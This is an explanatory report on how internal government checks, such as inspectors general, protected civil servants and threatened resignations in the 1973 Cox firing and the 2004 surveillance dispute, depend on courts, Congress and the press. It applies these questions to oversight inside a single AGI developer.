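# Do internal checks work without courts, legislatures and the press behind them? From government agencies to a sole AGI developer

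## The argument that internal checks depend on outside enforcers

An internal check is an office, rule or job protection inside an organisation that is meant to restrain its leaders. Examples include an inspector who audits a ministry and a rule that stops a minister from sacking an engineer over an unwelcome finding. Governments rely heavily on such checks, and companies that develop artificial intelligence have set up internal overseers too. An outside enforcer is a body, such as a court, a legislature or the press, that the leaders do not control and that can expose, reverse or punish what they do. An internal check's backing is the support it gets from outside enforcers.

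American lawyers and political scientists have argued for about two decades over how much internal checks depend on courts, legislatures and the press, mostly with the presidency in mind. One answer, called the dependence thesis here, is that internal checks restrain leaders only to the extent that these outside enforcers back them. If that is right, an inspector in a country without independent courts does little to restrain its leaders. The same would be true of a safety board inside a sole AGI developer, meaning a single company, state project or consortium that alone controls the most capable AI systems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Such a developer might employ many inspectors but have no outside enforcers to back them.

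### Five kinds of check

The law professor Neal Katyal started much of the modern argument with an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*. The internal checks he discussed include most of the ones a newcomer needs to know.

Overlapping offices are agencies with partly the same job. Katyal (2006), in *Internal Separation of Powers*, used the State and Defense Departments as his example. He argued that if each has to persuade the other before a question goes to the president, weak arguments are less likely to reach the president.

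Protected civil servants are career staff with removal protection, meaning they can be dismissed only for stated causes or by a set procedure. In the United States, this protection grew slowly out of the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace a system in which parties handed out government jobs as rewards. *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers* (Michaels, 2015) reports that around 1887 civil servants made up little more than a tenth of the federal workforce, and even they had no real job security. By the end of Harry Truman's presidency, over nine tenths of the workforce were civil servants, and nearly all of them were protected from dismissal at will.

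Inspectors general investigate fraud and mismanagement within their own agencies. More than fifty were serving when Katyal wrote, and the law required them to report their findings to Congress twice a year. Internal adjudicators settle disputes between parts of the government. The best known is the Office of Legal Counsel, a small office in the Justice Department that rules on legal disagreements between agencies and advises the president. Reporting duties require leaders to tell the legislature what they have done. For example, a president who approves a covert operation must report it to Congress as soon as possible and before it starts.

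A reporting duty is already partly an external check, because the executive must write the report but someone outside the executive reads it. If that reader does nothing, the duty produces only paperwork.

### Katyal's "second-best"

Katyal complained in 2006 that Congress had stopped doing its part. Within a week of the September 11, 2001 attacks, both houses authorised the use of military force, and two months later they passed the PATRIOT Act. After that, by his account, they did very little. They passed no law on detaining American citizens and neither approved nor regulated the military commissions that President Bush set up to try prisoners. The one exception, a 2005 ban on torture, came with provisions that took cases away from the courts.

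Katyal attributed this to the obstacles Congress faces, not to laziness. Congress once had a "legislative veto", which let it cancel an agency's action without passing a new law, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Since then a president has been able to read a vague statute as a grant of power, count on judges to defer to that reading, and veto any bill that tries to take the power back. Congress can override the veto only with a supermajority in both houses. Katyal pointed out that Senator John McCain could persuade all ninety-nine other senators and still lose in the House. Members who foresee this tend not to try, and members of the president's own party have even less reason to.

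Katyal therefore proposed a "second-best" in which parts of the executive check each other if the legislature no longer checks the executive. He wanted a statute requiring the White House to consult the relevant agencies before big decisions, time permitting. He also wanted job protections closer to those of the Foreign Service, the diplomatic corps, where selection boards that include outsiders decide promotions from written evaluations. He admired the Foreign Service's Dissent Channel, set up in 1971. Any officer can use it to send a disagreement to the top of the State Department, and in most cases will get a substantive reply within two months. Finally, he wanted a new official, a Director of Adjudication, to take over the Office of Legal Counsel's role as a judge. The Office's leaders were political appointees who also advised the president, and Katyal thought no one in that position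 could judge neutrally. The Director would serve a four-year term straddling two presidencies and would be protected from removal.

Katyal's design still let the president overrule the Director. He thought there were good reasons to believe the Constitution required this, and he wanted presidents to be able to move fast in an emergency. To discourage presidents from overruling the Director whenever it suited them, he suggested that each overruling could trigger a report to Congress, whose members could then hold hearings and draw media attention to it. He had a precedent in Justice Department rules he had helped draft, under which the attorney general could block a special prosecutor's proposed step but had to notify Congress. In his words, "modest internal checks, buoyed by reporting requirements, can create sufficient deterrent costs."

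The argument is somewhat circular, because the essay starts from a Congress that does not act and ends with a deterrent that works only if Congress might act. Katyal conceded that a Congress run by the president's party might do nothing however much material it received. He relied partly on the two-year election cycle, and he proposed letting the minority party call its own oversight hearings during one-party rule. A hearing also does not need the supermajority that a law does, so a legislature too weak to overturn a decision may still be able to make it embarrassing. But in 2006 only the majority could call oversight hearings, so during one-party rule the deterrent depended on a reform that nobody had adopted.

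Part of Katyal's case doesn't depend on outsiders. Franklin Roosevelt deliberately gave his subordinates overlapping jobs, and as a result he knew more about his own government than Dwight Eisenhower did with a tidier organization (Katyal takes the comparison from the political scientist Richard Neustadt). A leader who wants good information therefore has a selfish reason to keep rivals around. But this is little evidence that overlap can restrain a leader who doesn't want to be checked. On that question, Katyal concluded that overlap alone "collapses under the weight of presidential influence." State and Defense had overlapping jurisdiction after 2001, yet this failed to curb the excesses of the war on terror. Senior White House officials hid the final details of the military commission plan from the secretary of state and the national security adviser. Where officials did consult the agencies,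 the agencies had already given in to political pressure, and the Office of Legal Counsel was too compromised to referee.

### "Likely fifth-best"

William Howell, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, replied to Katyal within weeks. In *Political Checks on a Politicized Presidency* (2006), he wrote that he thought Katyal had exaggerated both the problem and the merits of the solution.

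Howell's criticism of Katyal's account of the problem was partly about method. A silent Congress may be cowed or may agree with the president, and counting statutes cannot distinguish the two without a separate measure of what members want. He also thought Katyal had missed the ways Congress influences a president without legislating. Hearings, investigations and public criticism all make it politically harder for a president to act alone. He listed cases in which the Bush administration took an extreme position and then retreated when it met opposition, including the subpoena powers of the 9/11 Commission, the Dubai ports deal, domestic surveillance and the interrogation of detainees. With Jon Pevehouse, he had also studied half a century of decisions to send troops abroad. They found that presidents who faced strong, unified opponents in Congress used force less often and took longer to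 begin, while those with allies there did more or less as they chose.

Howell asked who would put Katyal's solution in place. Stronger protections for the bureaucracy would have to come from Congress, which, by Katyal's own account, had little interest in controlling the president. Katyal had anticipated this objection. He argued that broad redesigns pass more easily than particular policies because they cut across interest groups and each group finds something in them to like. His example was the Homeland Security Act of 2002. But Katyal himself reports that the Act weakened civil-service protections for about 170,000 federal workers, so Congress used that redesign of the executive to remove a check.

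Howell also doubted Katyal's interpretation of redundancy. Eisenhower came to office after twenty years of Democratic presidents and found a bureaucracy full of Democratic appointees. A president in that position may build new agencies alongside the old ones rather than fight the appointees. The resulting overlap is a product of political struggle, and it doesn't oblige the next president to listen to all sides instead of the side he already agrees with.

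Howell therefore thought "second-best" was far too generous. He ranked internal checks "likely fifth-best", behind Congress, the courts, the public and even international organisations. He argued that members of Congress have their own voters, election calendar, money and constitutional powers, while even a well-insulated bureaucrat has none of these. He allowed that agencies can occasionally be a useful check, but he would put more faith in the opposition party winning the House and Senate.

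*Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), Katyal's companion piece to the essay, tends to support the ranking. In it he argued that the Office of Legal Counsel had judged the law badly since 2001, citing a run of Supreme Court decisions that rejected its positions on military commissions, access to the courts for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the Geneva Conventions and the detention of citizens. (Katyal was lead counsel in one of those cases.) The Court, an outside enforcer, had caught errors that the office made as an internal adjudicator. In the longer essay, Katyal replied that courts often intervene too late, if at all.

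Later research on Congress partly supports each man. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed, which favors Howell's view. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, tested whether oversight works, using improper payments by federal agencies as their measure. They found that hearings reduce these payments, but only by a small amount relative to the size of the problem. Improper payments are very different from secret detention, so the result does not apply directly, but it is a reason not to assume that an active outside enforcer has much power.

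### Checks that work in pairs

Katyal and Howell both treated internal and external checks as alternatives to be ranked. In *The Interdependent Relationship Between Internal and External Separation of Powers* (2009), the law professor Gillian Metzger argued instead that the two reinforce each other, and that legal doctrine had generally failed to connect them.

Judicial review shows how an outside enforcer can give internal objections force. When somebody challenges an agency's decision in court, the judge looks at the record behind it, much of which career staff have compiled. Metzger observed, in a passage that Michaels quotes, that evidence of leaders overriding career staff's objections often leads to more rigorous review. An objection that the agency's head could otherwise have ignored therefore raises the agency's odds of losing. It also helps the court, which might not otherwise have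 known where to look for problems.

Jon Michaels, a law professor at UCLA, gave the insiders more credit than Metzger's pairing requires. In his account, three rivals share power over an American agency: the political appointees at the top, the civil servants under them, and the members of the public who comment on its rules, request its documents and sue it. He compared Congress and the courts to the Greek gods, powerful but easily distracted, and argued that the durable checks on an agency's head come from the civil servants and the public.

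By the definitions used here, most of Michaels's public belongs among the outside enforcers, so his claim about internal restraint depends on the civil service. He argues that civil servants have power mainly because they can object without much fear of dismissal and because their bosses cannot do without them. A department's appointees are too few, and often too inexperienced, to draft rules, run the analysis or administer programmes, so they hand that work to career staff. Job security holds only while some tribunal will enforce it, but a leader's need for skilled staff comes from the work itself. That need would remain even if every court in the country closed, for as long as the leader had no other way to get the work done.

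Michaels calls his own picture of the civil service sanguine, and grants that staff may be inept, captured by industry or busy with their own politics. He also acknowledges that the checks are "spawned, nurtured, and sustained by Congress and the judiciary". *Of Constitutional Custodians and Regulatory Rivals* (Michaels, 2016) makes stronger claims about both the internal checks and their outside support. It calls the administrative sphere largely self-regulating, and casts judges, presidents and legislators as its custodians. It leaves open how long that sphere would keep regulating itself without them.

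### Three claims under one name

To say that internal checks "depend" on outsiders can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

The mildest version of the argument is that outside bodies create the internal checks. This was Howell's point about Congress, and it is mostly true of American government. But a secretary of state set up the Dissent Channel because he thought he was not hearing contrary views, and the Justice Department wrote its own special prosecutor rules. Even where the claim is true, it implies little about whether a check still needs those outside bodies once it exists.

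A stronger claim is that outside bodies stop leaders from dismissing the checks, depriving them of resources or bypassing them. Sinnar (2018), in *Internal Oversight and the Tenuous Protection of Norms*, showed that inspectors general had little formal protection at the time. The statute gave them no fixed term and did not limit dismissal to good cause, so a president had only to give Congress thirty days' notice. They were protected mainly by a convention against removing them for partisan reasons. Greenberg and Dearborn, in *Congressional Expectations of Presidential Self-Restraint*, found that Congress had written a series of laws since the 1970s, covering posts from the director of the FBI to the inspectors general, on the assumption that presidents would decline to use powers they legally held. Such a convention has force if people object loudly when it is broken. In January 2017 the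 incoming Trump administration's staff told several inspectors general to expect to leave. The inspectors protested, members of Congress intervened, and the White House counsel withdrew the threat. It is unclear whether the inspectors' protest or the pressure from Congress brought about the withdrawal.

In its strongest form, the argument is that internal checks get all their force from outside bodies. Sinnar comes closest to supporting this. She noted that most internal overseers can neither give officials orders nor punish those who break the rules. They can investigate, persuade and shame, but shaming requires an audience. She worried that polarisation was weakening even that, because a public divided by party judges a critical report by whose administration it criticises. But overseers can persuade officials in private, and a leader's need for staff can also restrain the leader without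 outside help. Neither Sinnar nor Howell claims that all the force comes from outside, and Michaels plainly rejects the idea.

The differences between these claims matter a great deal for a sole AGI developer. If only the creation claim holds, good checks set up before outsiders lost power over the developer would keep working afterward. If the protection claim holds, they would last until the developer's leaders wanted to remove them. If the total claim holds, they would stop working as soon as outsiders lost that power, even if every office were still staffed.

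### One complaint, from discovery to penalty

A hypothetical case shows the role of outside enforcers. A career lawyer in a federal department discovers that the secretary's office has told staff to hold detainees longer than the statute allows.

Somebody first has to detect the breach, and insiders are better placed to do that than outsiders. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators look for problems themselves, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they set up rules that let other people complain and respond when somebody does. They held that Congress prefers fire alarms. One reason is that the executive is too large for legislators to patrol. According to a figure Michaels cites, it had about ten civilian employees for every legislative one in the early New Deal, and nearly forty-four by 2010. Committees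 also have a selfish reason to respond to complaints. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe how chairs use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents. But somebody has to know about a breach to complain about it, and in a secret detention programme that can only be an insider.

The lawyer next has to report what she knows. A dissent channel would carry her memo upwards, quite possibly to the people who gave the order. Whistleblower laws let her go straight to Congress, and an inspector general could put her finding in a regular report. She needs outsiders to receive her report and give her some protection against reprisal. Where no channel works, information can stay hidden for a long time. President Bush decided how the Geneva Conventions applied to detainees in February 2002. The public learned the basis for his decisions two years later, from a leak.

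Someone then has to decide whether the order is lawful. An internal adjudicator can do this competently and faster than a court, but a president can set aside its decision much more easily than a court's judgment. Sinnar points out that no law requires a president to ask the Office of Legal Counsel or stops him from bypassing it. If Katyal's Director ruled against a president, the president could overrule her.

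Insiders have less power to punish a leader than outsiders do. Judges can void the order, Congress can cut the department's money, and voters can remove the party responsible. The lawyer and her colleagues can refuse to carry out the order, carry it out slowly, or resign. This hurts a leader who needs them, but the insiders themselves usually suffer first.

### When a leader overrides a check

An override is a leader's act of ignoring, dismissing or abolishing an internal check. A rule of thumb helps to compare cases as different as a president and a company board. It is this report's own device and comes from none of the writers above. A leader overrides a check when

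G > pS + R

Here G is the leader's gain from overriding the check, minus any benefit the check gave him (Roosevelt would have lost good information). The chance that an outside enforcer learns of the override and acts on it is p, and S is the penalty it then imposes. R is the loss that insiders can impose on the leader without outside help.

Most of the dispute can be described in terms of p, S and R. Katyal's reporting duties are meant to raise p. Howell's findings on troop deployments suggest that both p and S change with the party balance in Congress, and Sinnar worries that polarisation is shrinking S. Metzger argues that p depends partly on insiders, because a court can learn from their objections where to look. Michaels says the most about R, in his account of indispensable civil servants.

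Without outside enforcers, p falls to zero and the condition becomes G > R. In its strongest form, the dependence thesis holds that R is then also zero. Economists use models of self-enforcing power-sharing, discussed later with the courts of single rulers, to study when R alone might be enough.

The formula treats p as fixed, but a leader can often lower it. Dismissing an inspector general removes one check and also makes it less likely that anyone outside hears about the next override. R is also hard to pin down, because some of what looks like insiders' own power depends on outsiders. A resignation hurts a leader partly through the loss of a capable person and partly through the headlines, which require a press. A refusal to obey delays a leader who cannot replace the person refusing, but whether he can replace that person immediately may depend on a court that enforces removal protection.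 The part of R that would remain if no outsider found out consists of lost labour, lost knowledge and delay. It is hard to measure in an ordinary government, where insiders almost never act without some outsider being able to find out.

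## Officials who threatened to resign: Watergate in 1973 and secret surveillance in 2004

Officials can penalize a leader by resigning, and they need no statute, budget or permission to do it. Senior officials in the US Justice Department have resigned, or threatened to, in disputes with two presidents. In 1973, two of them refused an order and left, and the president had it carried out the same day. In 2004, a larger group only threatened to leave. The public knew nothing about the threat, but the president backed down within a week.

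### The dismissal of Archibald Cox

In June 1972 burglars broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building in Washington. By the following spring the investigation had reached President Richard Nixon's staff. While the Senate was considering Elliot Richardson for attorney general that spring, he and its Judiciary Committee negotiated a regulation that created a Watergate special prosecutor inside the Justice Department. The prosecutor could investigate the president and decide whether to contest his claims of executive privilege. The attorney general could not remove the prosecutor "except for extraordinary improprieties on his part." Richardson gave the job to Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor.

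In *Nader v. Bork*, the district judge Gerhard Gesell (1973) described what happened next. Cox insisted that the White House obey a court order, which it could no longer appeal, to hand over tape recordings of Nixon's conversations. Nixon ordered the Justice Department to dismiss Cox. Richardson resigned rather than do it. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork then became acting attorney general on October 20 and dismissed Cox the same day in a two-sentence letter. Three days later, Bork revoked the regulation that had created Cox's office, backdating the change to October 21.

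The refusals did not stop Nixon. He needed only one official to sign the letter, and the third one he asked did so. The removal protection also failed, since Cox was fired even though the government admitted that he had committed no extraordinary impropriety.

The office was back within three weeks. A new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, took his oath on November 5 under a regulation almost identical to the old one. The single addition made him harder to remove than Cox had been, because the president would first have to find a consensus among named congressional leaders, even to remove him for an extraordinary impropriety. By then members of both houses had introduced bills to put the investigation beyond the president's control, and Representatives Jerome Waldie and Bella Abzug had introduced resolutions to impeach him, partly over the dismissal. Gesell wrote of "considerable public distrust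 of government." The two senior insiders who had objected were gone, so the pressure that restored the office almost certainly came from outside.

The court acted later and played a smaller part than the case's fame suggests. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader had sued along with three members of Congress. Judge Gesell removed Nader from the case because he had no legal stake in it, but let the members continue because they had to vote on the pending bills and perhaps on impeachment. On November 14 he ruled that Cox's firing was illegal. He reasoned that a regulation issued under a statute has the force of law and binds the department that issued it until it properly repeals the regulation. Bork's repeal did not count because he had abolished Cox's office and then recreated it within weeks, which Gesell called "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox.

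But Gesell issued only a declaration and refused every injunction the plaintiffs asked for. Cox had not joined the suit or asked for his job back, and he was returning to Harvard. Reinstating him would also have disrupted Jaworski's work. Gesell rejected a suggestion that judges appoint and supervise the prosecutor, because courts must not prosecute the cases they try. He also held that Richardson's promises to the Senate, whatever their moral weight, had no legal effect.

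The investigation had resumed nine days before the ruling, so the court did not restore it. But the judgment made a second dismissal riskier. Gesell noted that the government might dismiss Jaworski too "if he presses too hard", and through his ruling he told Nixon in advance that this would be unlawful. Jaworski took the fight over the tapes to the Supreme Court and won in July 1974. Nixon resigned the next month.

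The dependence thesis fits 1973 well, since the internal check failed within a day and outside enforcers restored it. The refusals may still have mattered as a signal, though a signal works only if someone receives it. A dismissal carried out quietly by a willing attorney general would probably have alarmed fewer people.

### One lawyer for nineteen months

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some communications inside the United States without a court order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required an order from a special secret court. Bush renewed the programme about every forty-five days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful.

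The main official account of what followed is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Congress ordered the investigation in 2008. The report drew on about 200 interviews and on notes that officials took at the time. Several central figures declined to be interviewed or did not reply, including Attorney General John Ashcroft and the vice president's counsel, David Addington. The report therefore relies heavily on the people who objected and on Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel.

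Apart from the people running the programme, Bush personally decided who could know about it. Until May 2003 he gave access to only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI: Ashcroft, the intelligence lawyer James Baker, and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel. Ashcroft approved the programme on the day he first heard of it. Yoo wrote the legal opinions alone, although colleagues normally review the office's opinions rigorously. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned of Yoo's role from the press years later. Ashcroft asked the White House to give access to his deputy and his chief of staff, but it did not agree. The NSA's inspector general did not get access until August 2002.

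The White House had overridden the Office of Legal Counsel, even though nobody lost a job. It had the office's approval without its scrutiny. This was also much easier than dismissing Cox had been, because outsiders could not object to the exclusion of lawyers from a programme they had never heard of.

The check recovered largely because people changed jobs. Yoo left in May 2003. The White House picked Patrick Philbin to take over his role, and Philbin persuaded Addington to admit Jack Goldsmith, the office's new head, to the program. The two soon found serious problems in Yoo's work. Yoo had argued that Congress never clearly meant FISA to limit the president's national security searches. But the Act allows warrantless surveillance for fifteen days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress had considered war and set a limit for it. Yoo had not mentioned that section or discussed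 *Youngstown*, the 1952 Supreme Court case that lawyers usually start from when a president and Congress claim the same power. His memos also misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing, so they could not show that those activities were legal.

Goldsmith and Philbin tried to build a better defence by arguing that Congress had exempted some of the surveillance from FISA when it authorised military force after September 11. This argument covered most but not all of the programme. According to the *NSA IG Report*, a draft by the agency's Inspector General that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the Office of Legal Counsel found three of the four kinds of collection supportable: the content of phone calls, the content of emails, and phone metadata (which number called which, and when). It found that FISA and the criminal wiretap law prohibited the method the NSA used for the fourth, the bulk collection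 of internet metadata.

The famous confrontation was about that fourth kind. Wittes (2013), in *The NSA IG Draft Report*, concluded that the internal fight was therefore not about warrantless wiretapping, although most people had assumed it was when the story came out. This is slightly too strong, because the five inspectors general found that Justice Department lawyers had also raised concerns about the wiretapping over several months, though nobody threatened to resign over those.

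### A week in March 2004

The authorisation was due to expire on March 11. On March 4 Ashcroft agreed with his new deputy, James Comey, that the programme had legal problems. Hours later Ashcroft was in hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey became acting attorney general. Two days later, Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House that certain activities had to stop.

Gonzales asked for a thirty-day extension, but Goldsmith would not recommend one. The Justice Department's lawyers were not invited to a White House meeting on March 9, where Vice President Dick Cheney suggested that Bush might have to renew the programme without the department. The FBI director, Robert Mueller, replied, "I could have a problem with that." Later that day Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives, but Comey still refused.

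On the afternoon of March 10 the White House briefed eight leaders of Congress on the programme, again without anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales later said their consensus was that the programme should continue. Three of the eight, Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, disputed this.

That evening, on Bush's instructions, Gonzales and the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the renewal document to Ashcroft in intensive care. Comey had heard they were coming and got there first, with Goldsmith and Philbin close behind. By Comey's account, Ashcroft told the visitors his legal objections "in very strong terms", then said it didn't matter because he was not the attorney general, and pointed at Comey. According to the security detail's records, the visitors stayed for five minutes.

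Bush renewed the programme the next morning anyway. Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general, and Bush claimed in the new text that his powers as commander in chief displaced any contrary law, including FISA. The NSA still had to run the programme, and its Inspector General recorded that Addington asked Michael Hayden, the agency's director, "Will you do it?" Hayden agreed and gave three reasons: the members of Congress he had briefed the day before supported the programme, he knew its value, and the NSA's own lawyers thought it legal.

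Up to this point, events in 2004 resembled those in 1973, in that the department's leaders refused and someone else signed. But more people were prepared to resign in 2004. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters. At about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, Mueller wrote by hand that he was "forced to withdraw the FBI from participation" unless the attorney general clarified that the programme was legal, and that he would resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without legal advice. Ashcroft's chief of staff urged Comey to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with him. Comey later named five other officials he believed were prepared to leave, and thought that much of his own staff would have followed.

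Bush saw Comey and Mueller separately that morning. Comey thought from Bush's reaction that nobody had fully told the president about the department's objections. Bush asked for until May 6 to get the law changed. Mueller then told Bush that he was considering resigning, and Bush told him to work with Comey on the legal concerns so that the FBI could stay in the programme.

On March 16 Comey advised in writing that some of the activities should stop at once. Gonzales answered that evening that the president had already settled the legal question for the whole executive branch. Comey wrote a resignation letter that day, which said "we have been unable to right that wrong" (quoted in *Transpartisan Arguments the Government Won’t Want to Succeed*, on the blog emptywheel). On March 17 Bush gave way. Two days later he withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, and by March 26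 the NSA had stopped collecting it and blocked access to what it already held.

The 2004 dispute is the best evidence in American government against the dependence thesis. The officials won even though no court had ruled on the programme and no newspaper had reported on it. If Gonzales and Hayden described the March 10 briefing fairly, the few legislators who knew about the dispute weakened the officials' position, because Hayden counted the legislators' support for the programme as a reason to continue it.

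### Whether the threat needed an audience

The threat may have worked because the resignations would have exposed the secret. The presidential election was less than eight months away. If the attorney general, his deputy, the FBI director and the head of the Office of Legal Counsel had all left in one week, reporters and members of Congress would have asked why, and they would have kept asking even though the officials could not lawfully have described the classified programme. On this reading, Bush was afraid of Congress and the press, and the officials controlled whether either would start investigating.

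The other reading is that he was afraid of losing the people, the loss that the override condition calls R.

The prospect of resignations seems to have changed the White House's position, which fits both readings. Legal argument alone had not done so, though the White House had heard the objections since December 2003. Withholding the signature did not work either, because Gonzales signed instead and the NSA accepted his signature. Bush may not have known about the objections and may have changed his mind once Comey told him, which would make this a case of a leader benefiting from better information. But after that conversation he still wanted to continue until May, and his counsel was still rejecting the department's advice four days later.

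Bush's own explanation supports the first. In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), he recalled thinking of the resignations over Cox, a crisis he did not want to repeat, and of the media exposing his counterterrorism programmes while his administration fell apart. A memoir is weak evidence about motives six years earlier, particularly when the press had exposed the programme in the meantime. Still, the admission is awkward for a president, which makes it more credible. It suggests that he acted as he did in 2004 partly because Congress and the public had shown in 1973 how much a mass resignation could damage a president.

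The White House had also considered outside scrutiny from the beginning. No law required the attorney general to certify the programme, but Gonzales told the inspectors general that for "purely political considerations" the attorney general's approval would be valuable if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed it. If the White House wanted the signature partly as protection in such a review, then losing it mattered partly because outsiders could review the programme.

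But Gonzales gave other reasons too. The NSA was doing something new, and both its people and the private companies that helped with the collection needed to know that the attorney general had approved. These reasons concern cooperation, which a leader needs whether or not anyone is watching. It is hard to say how much that cooperation depended on the attorney general's approval, because the NSA and the companies both carried on without his signature after March 11.

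Mueller's threat is the best evidence for the second reading. He was proposing to take the FBI out of the programme, which would have lost the agency that followed up its leads inside the United States, even if nobody outside had ever heard of the withdrawal. Bush responded to that prospect by telling Mueller to find a way for the FBI to keep taking part. The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the programme's information generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, so the loss might have been smaller than it looked. But Bush's decision depended on what he believed, and he had told Comey that the programme saved lives. Nobody found out what a withdrawal would have done, because Comey decided on March 12 not to order the FBI out, after Goldsmith advised him that the president's legal determination bound the whole executive branch.

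Fear of exposure probably mattered more than fear of losing staff, though the evidence is thin and Mueller's threat would have hurt even if no outsider had learned of it. The case refutes one version of the dependence thesis, in which an outsider has to act before an internal check can work. It is much weaker evidence that the check would have held if no outsider could ever have found out.

Resignation works as a sanction only if the people leaving are hard to replace and there are enough of them. Nixon needed one willing official and found him on the third try. Bush faced losing the leaders of the Justice Department and the head of the FBI together. (The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI, discussed later, was the same kind of threat, made by far more people.) Officials can also carry out the threat only once. After they leave, they can't object to the next order, and the leader chooses their successors.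 Resigning may still be worthwhile if outsiders notice, but otherwise the leader loses some skilled staff and is rid of most of his opposition.

### What continued until the press found out

The officials won less than the hospital scene suggests. Bush gave up one of four kinds of collection, and only for 110 days. Justice Department and NSA lawyers immediately began looking for another legal basis for it, and on July 14, 2004, the secret surveillance court signed an order under a law written for devices that record whom a person contacts. The NSA Inspector General found that this gave the agency essentially the same authority as before, except that the order specified which data links it could use and limited how many people could see the data.

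The NSA continued the other three kinds of collection under the president's authority alone, gathering the content of international calls and emails without court orders, and phone metadata in bulk. The Office of Legal Counsel had found all of this lawful under its new argument, so the officials who had been ready to resign in March had no reason to object. But no court had tested that argument. The surveillance court's presiding judge knew about the programme, but her colleagues did not, and the NSA and the Justice Department never brought the court a case on its legality. Hayden and his staff briefed members of Congress or their staff seventeen times before the story broke. He said that nobody in any of the briefings had suggested stopping.

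*The New York Times* reported on the wiretapping in December 2005, twenty-one months after the confrontation. Bush acknowledged part of the programme within days, and the NSA's new director briefed the surveillance court's other judges in January 2006. One of the companies supplying phone records told the NSA that it no longer wanted to do so on the president's word and would prefer to be compelled by a court order. It had supplied the records for years, and the Office of Legal Counsel had told the government in May 2004 that collecting them was legally supportable. The surveillance court signed an order in May 2006.

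It took longer to bring the collection of calls' and emails' content under court orders. The press was not the only cause, because Justice Department lawyers had started working seriously on the orders in June 2005, six months before the story. The court approved them in January 2007, and the last presidential authorisation expired on February 1. The order for foreign targets cut the number of phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance from about 11,000 to 3,000.

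A leak can therefore support an internal check, but only if someone who knows the secret is willing to talk. By letting so few people know about the programme, Bush weakened the Justice Department's review and reduced the number of people who could have told a reporter. The public learned of the March 2004 dispute itself only from later press reports and Comey's testimony to the Senate in May 2007.

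Exposure did not end the surveillance either. The NSA complained that the new order for foreign targets was too burdensome to sustain, and Congress replaced it with a temporary law in August 2007 and a permanent one in July 2008. According to the inspectors general, the 2008 law gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he had admitted to.

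## Inspectors general before and after the dismissals of January 2025

Much of what the public knows about the 2004 surveillance dispute comes from inspectors general, who could read documents that most members of Congress never saw. Congress created the modern office in the Inspector General Act of 1978, one of its reforms after Watergate, and for decades Congress tended to protect the inspectors' authority. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed seventeen of them by email. The dismissals allow a rough comparison of the office under strong and much weaker backing, although staff cuts and government shutdowns in the same period make the effect of weaker backing harder to isolate.

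### Access without authority

An inspector general can demand nearly any record the agency holds, including classified files and material the government could keep from a court as a state secret. The agency's head may not block an investigation or a subpoena. Heads of national security agencies have a limited power to intervene, but they must notify Congress when they use it.

Inspectors general report serious problems to the agency's head and directly to Congress. *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (Sinnar, 2012) points out that other internal overseers, such as the president's Intelligence Oversight Board, report only to the executive. Reporting directly to Congress gives inspectors some leverage over an agency that won't cooperate.

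Like most internal overseers, inspectors general cannot order anyone to fix the problems they find. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, lists what they can do instead: publish a report, expose an official to criticism from Congress, generate bad press, or refer a case to law enforcement. Even the prosecutors who receive a referral work for an attorney general whom the president can dismiss.

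Presidents have always had to tell Congress their reasons for removing an inspector general, and since 2008 they have had to do so thirty days in advance. After Trump removed several inspectors general in his first term with little explanation, Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons." The law also restricts who can fill a vacancy temporarily. The post goes to the inspector general's first assistant unless the president picks another inspector general or a senior employee who had worked in an inspector general's office for more than ninety days before the vacancy.

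### Five reviews after September 11

The best evidence on how inspectors general performed while Congress still protected them is Sinnar's 2013 study, *Protecting Rights from Within?* It examines five of their investigations, into the detention of hundreds of immigrants after the September 11 attacks, the FBI's use of national security letters to get phone and email records, the CIA's interrogations, the transfer of the Canadian citizen Maher Arar to Syria, and the military's monitoring of domestic protests.

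Sinnar judged the reviews against five aims: revealing secret practices, identifying wrongful conduct, getting relief for victims, holding officials to account, and changing rules to prevent a repeat. The stronger reviews did well on the first two. Results were much weaker on the other three, though agencies rewrote many internal procedures.

The clearest success concerned phone records. Hundreds of times, the FBI had persuaded phone companies to hand over customers' records by falsely claiming that there was an emergency and that it had already requested grand jury subpoenas. The customers did not know, so they could not sue, and the companies had no reason to reveal that they had bypassed privacy laws. The Justice Department's inspector general exposed the practice in 2007, and the FBI banned it. Sinnar reports that its use had already dropped sharply once the FBI knew the inspector general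 was investigating. But the FBI then claimed a new legal basis for requesting the records, and when she wrote, Congress had not acted on the inspector general's request to control that authority.

The same inspector had criticized the immigrant detentions in 2003, when the Office of Legal Counsel had approved them and the courts had not yet settled whether they were legal. Unlike a judge, he could say that the government had treated innocent people badly without finding that it had broken the law. His report drew wide coverage and helped some former detainees win a settlement, but it did not lead to new limits on the government's power to detain immigrants.

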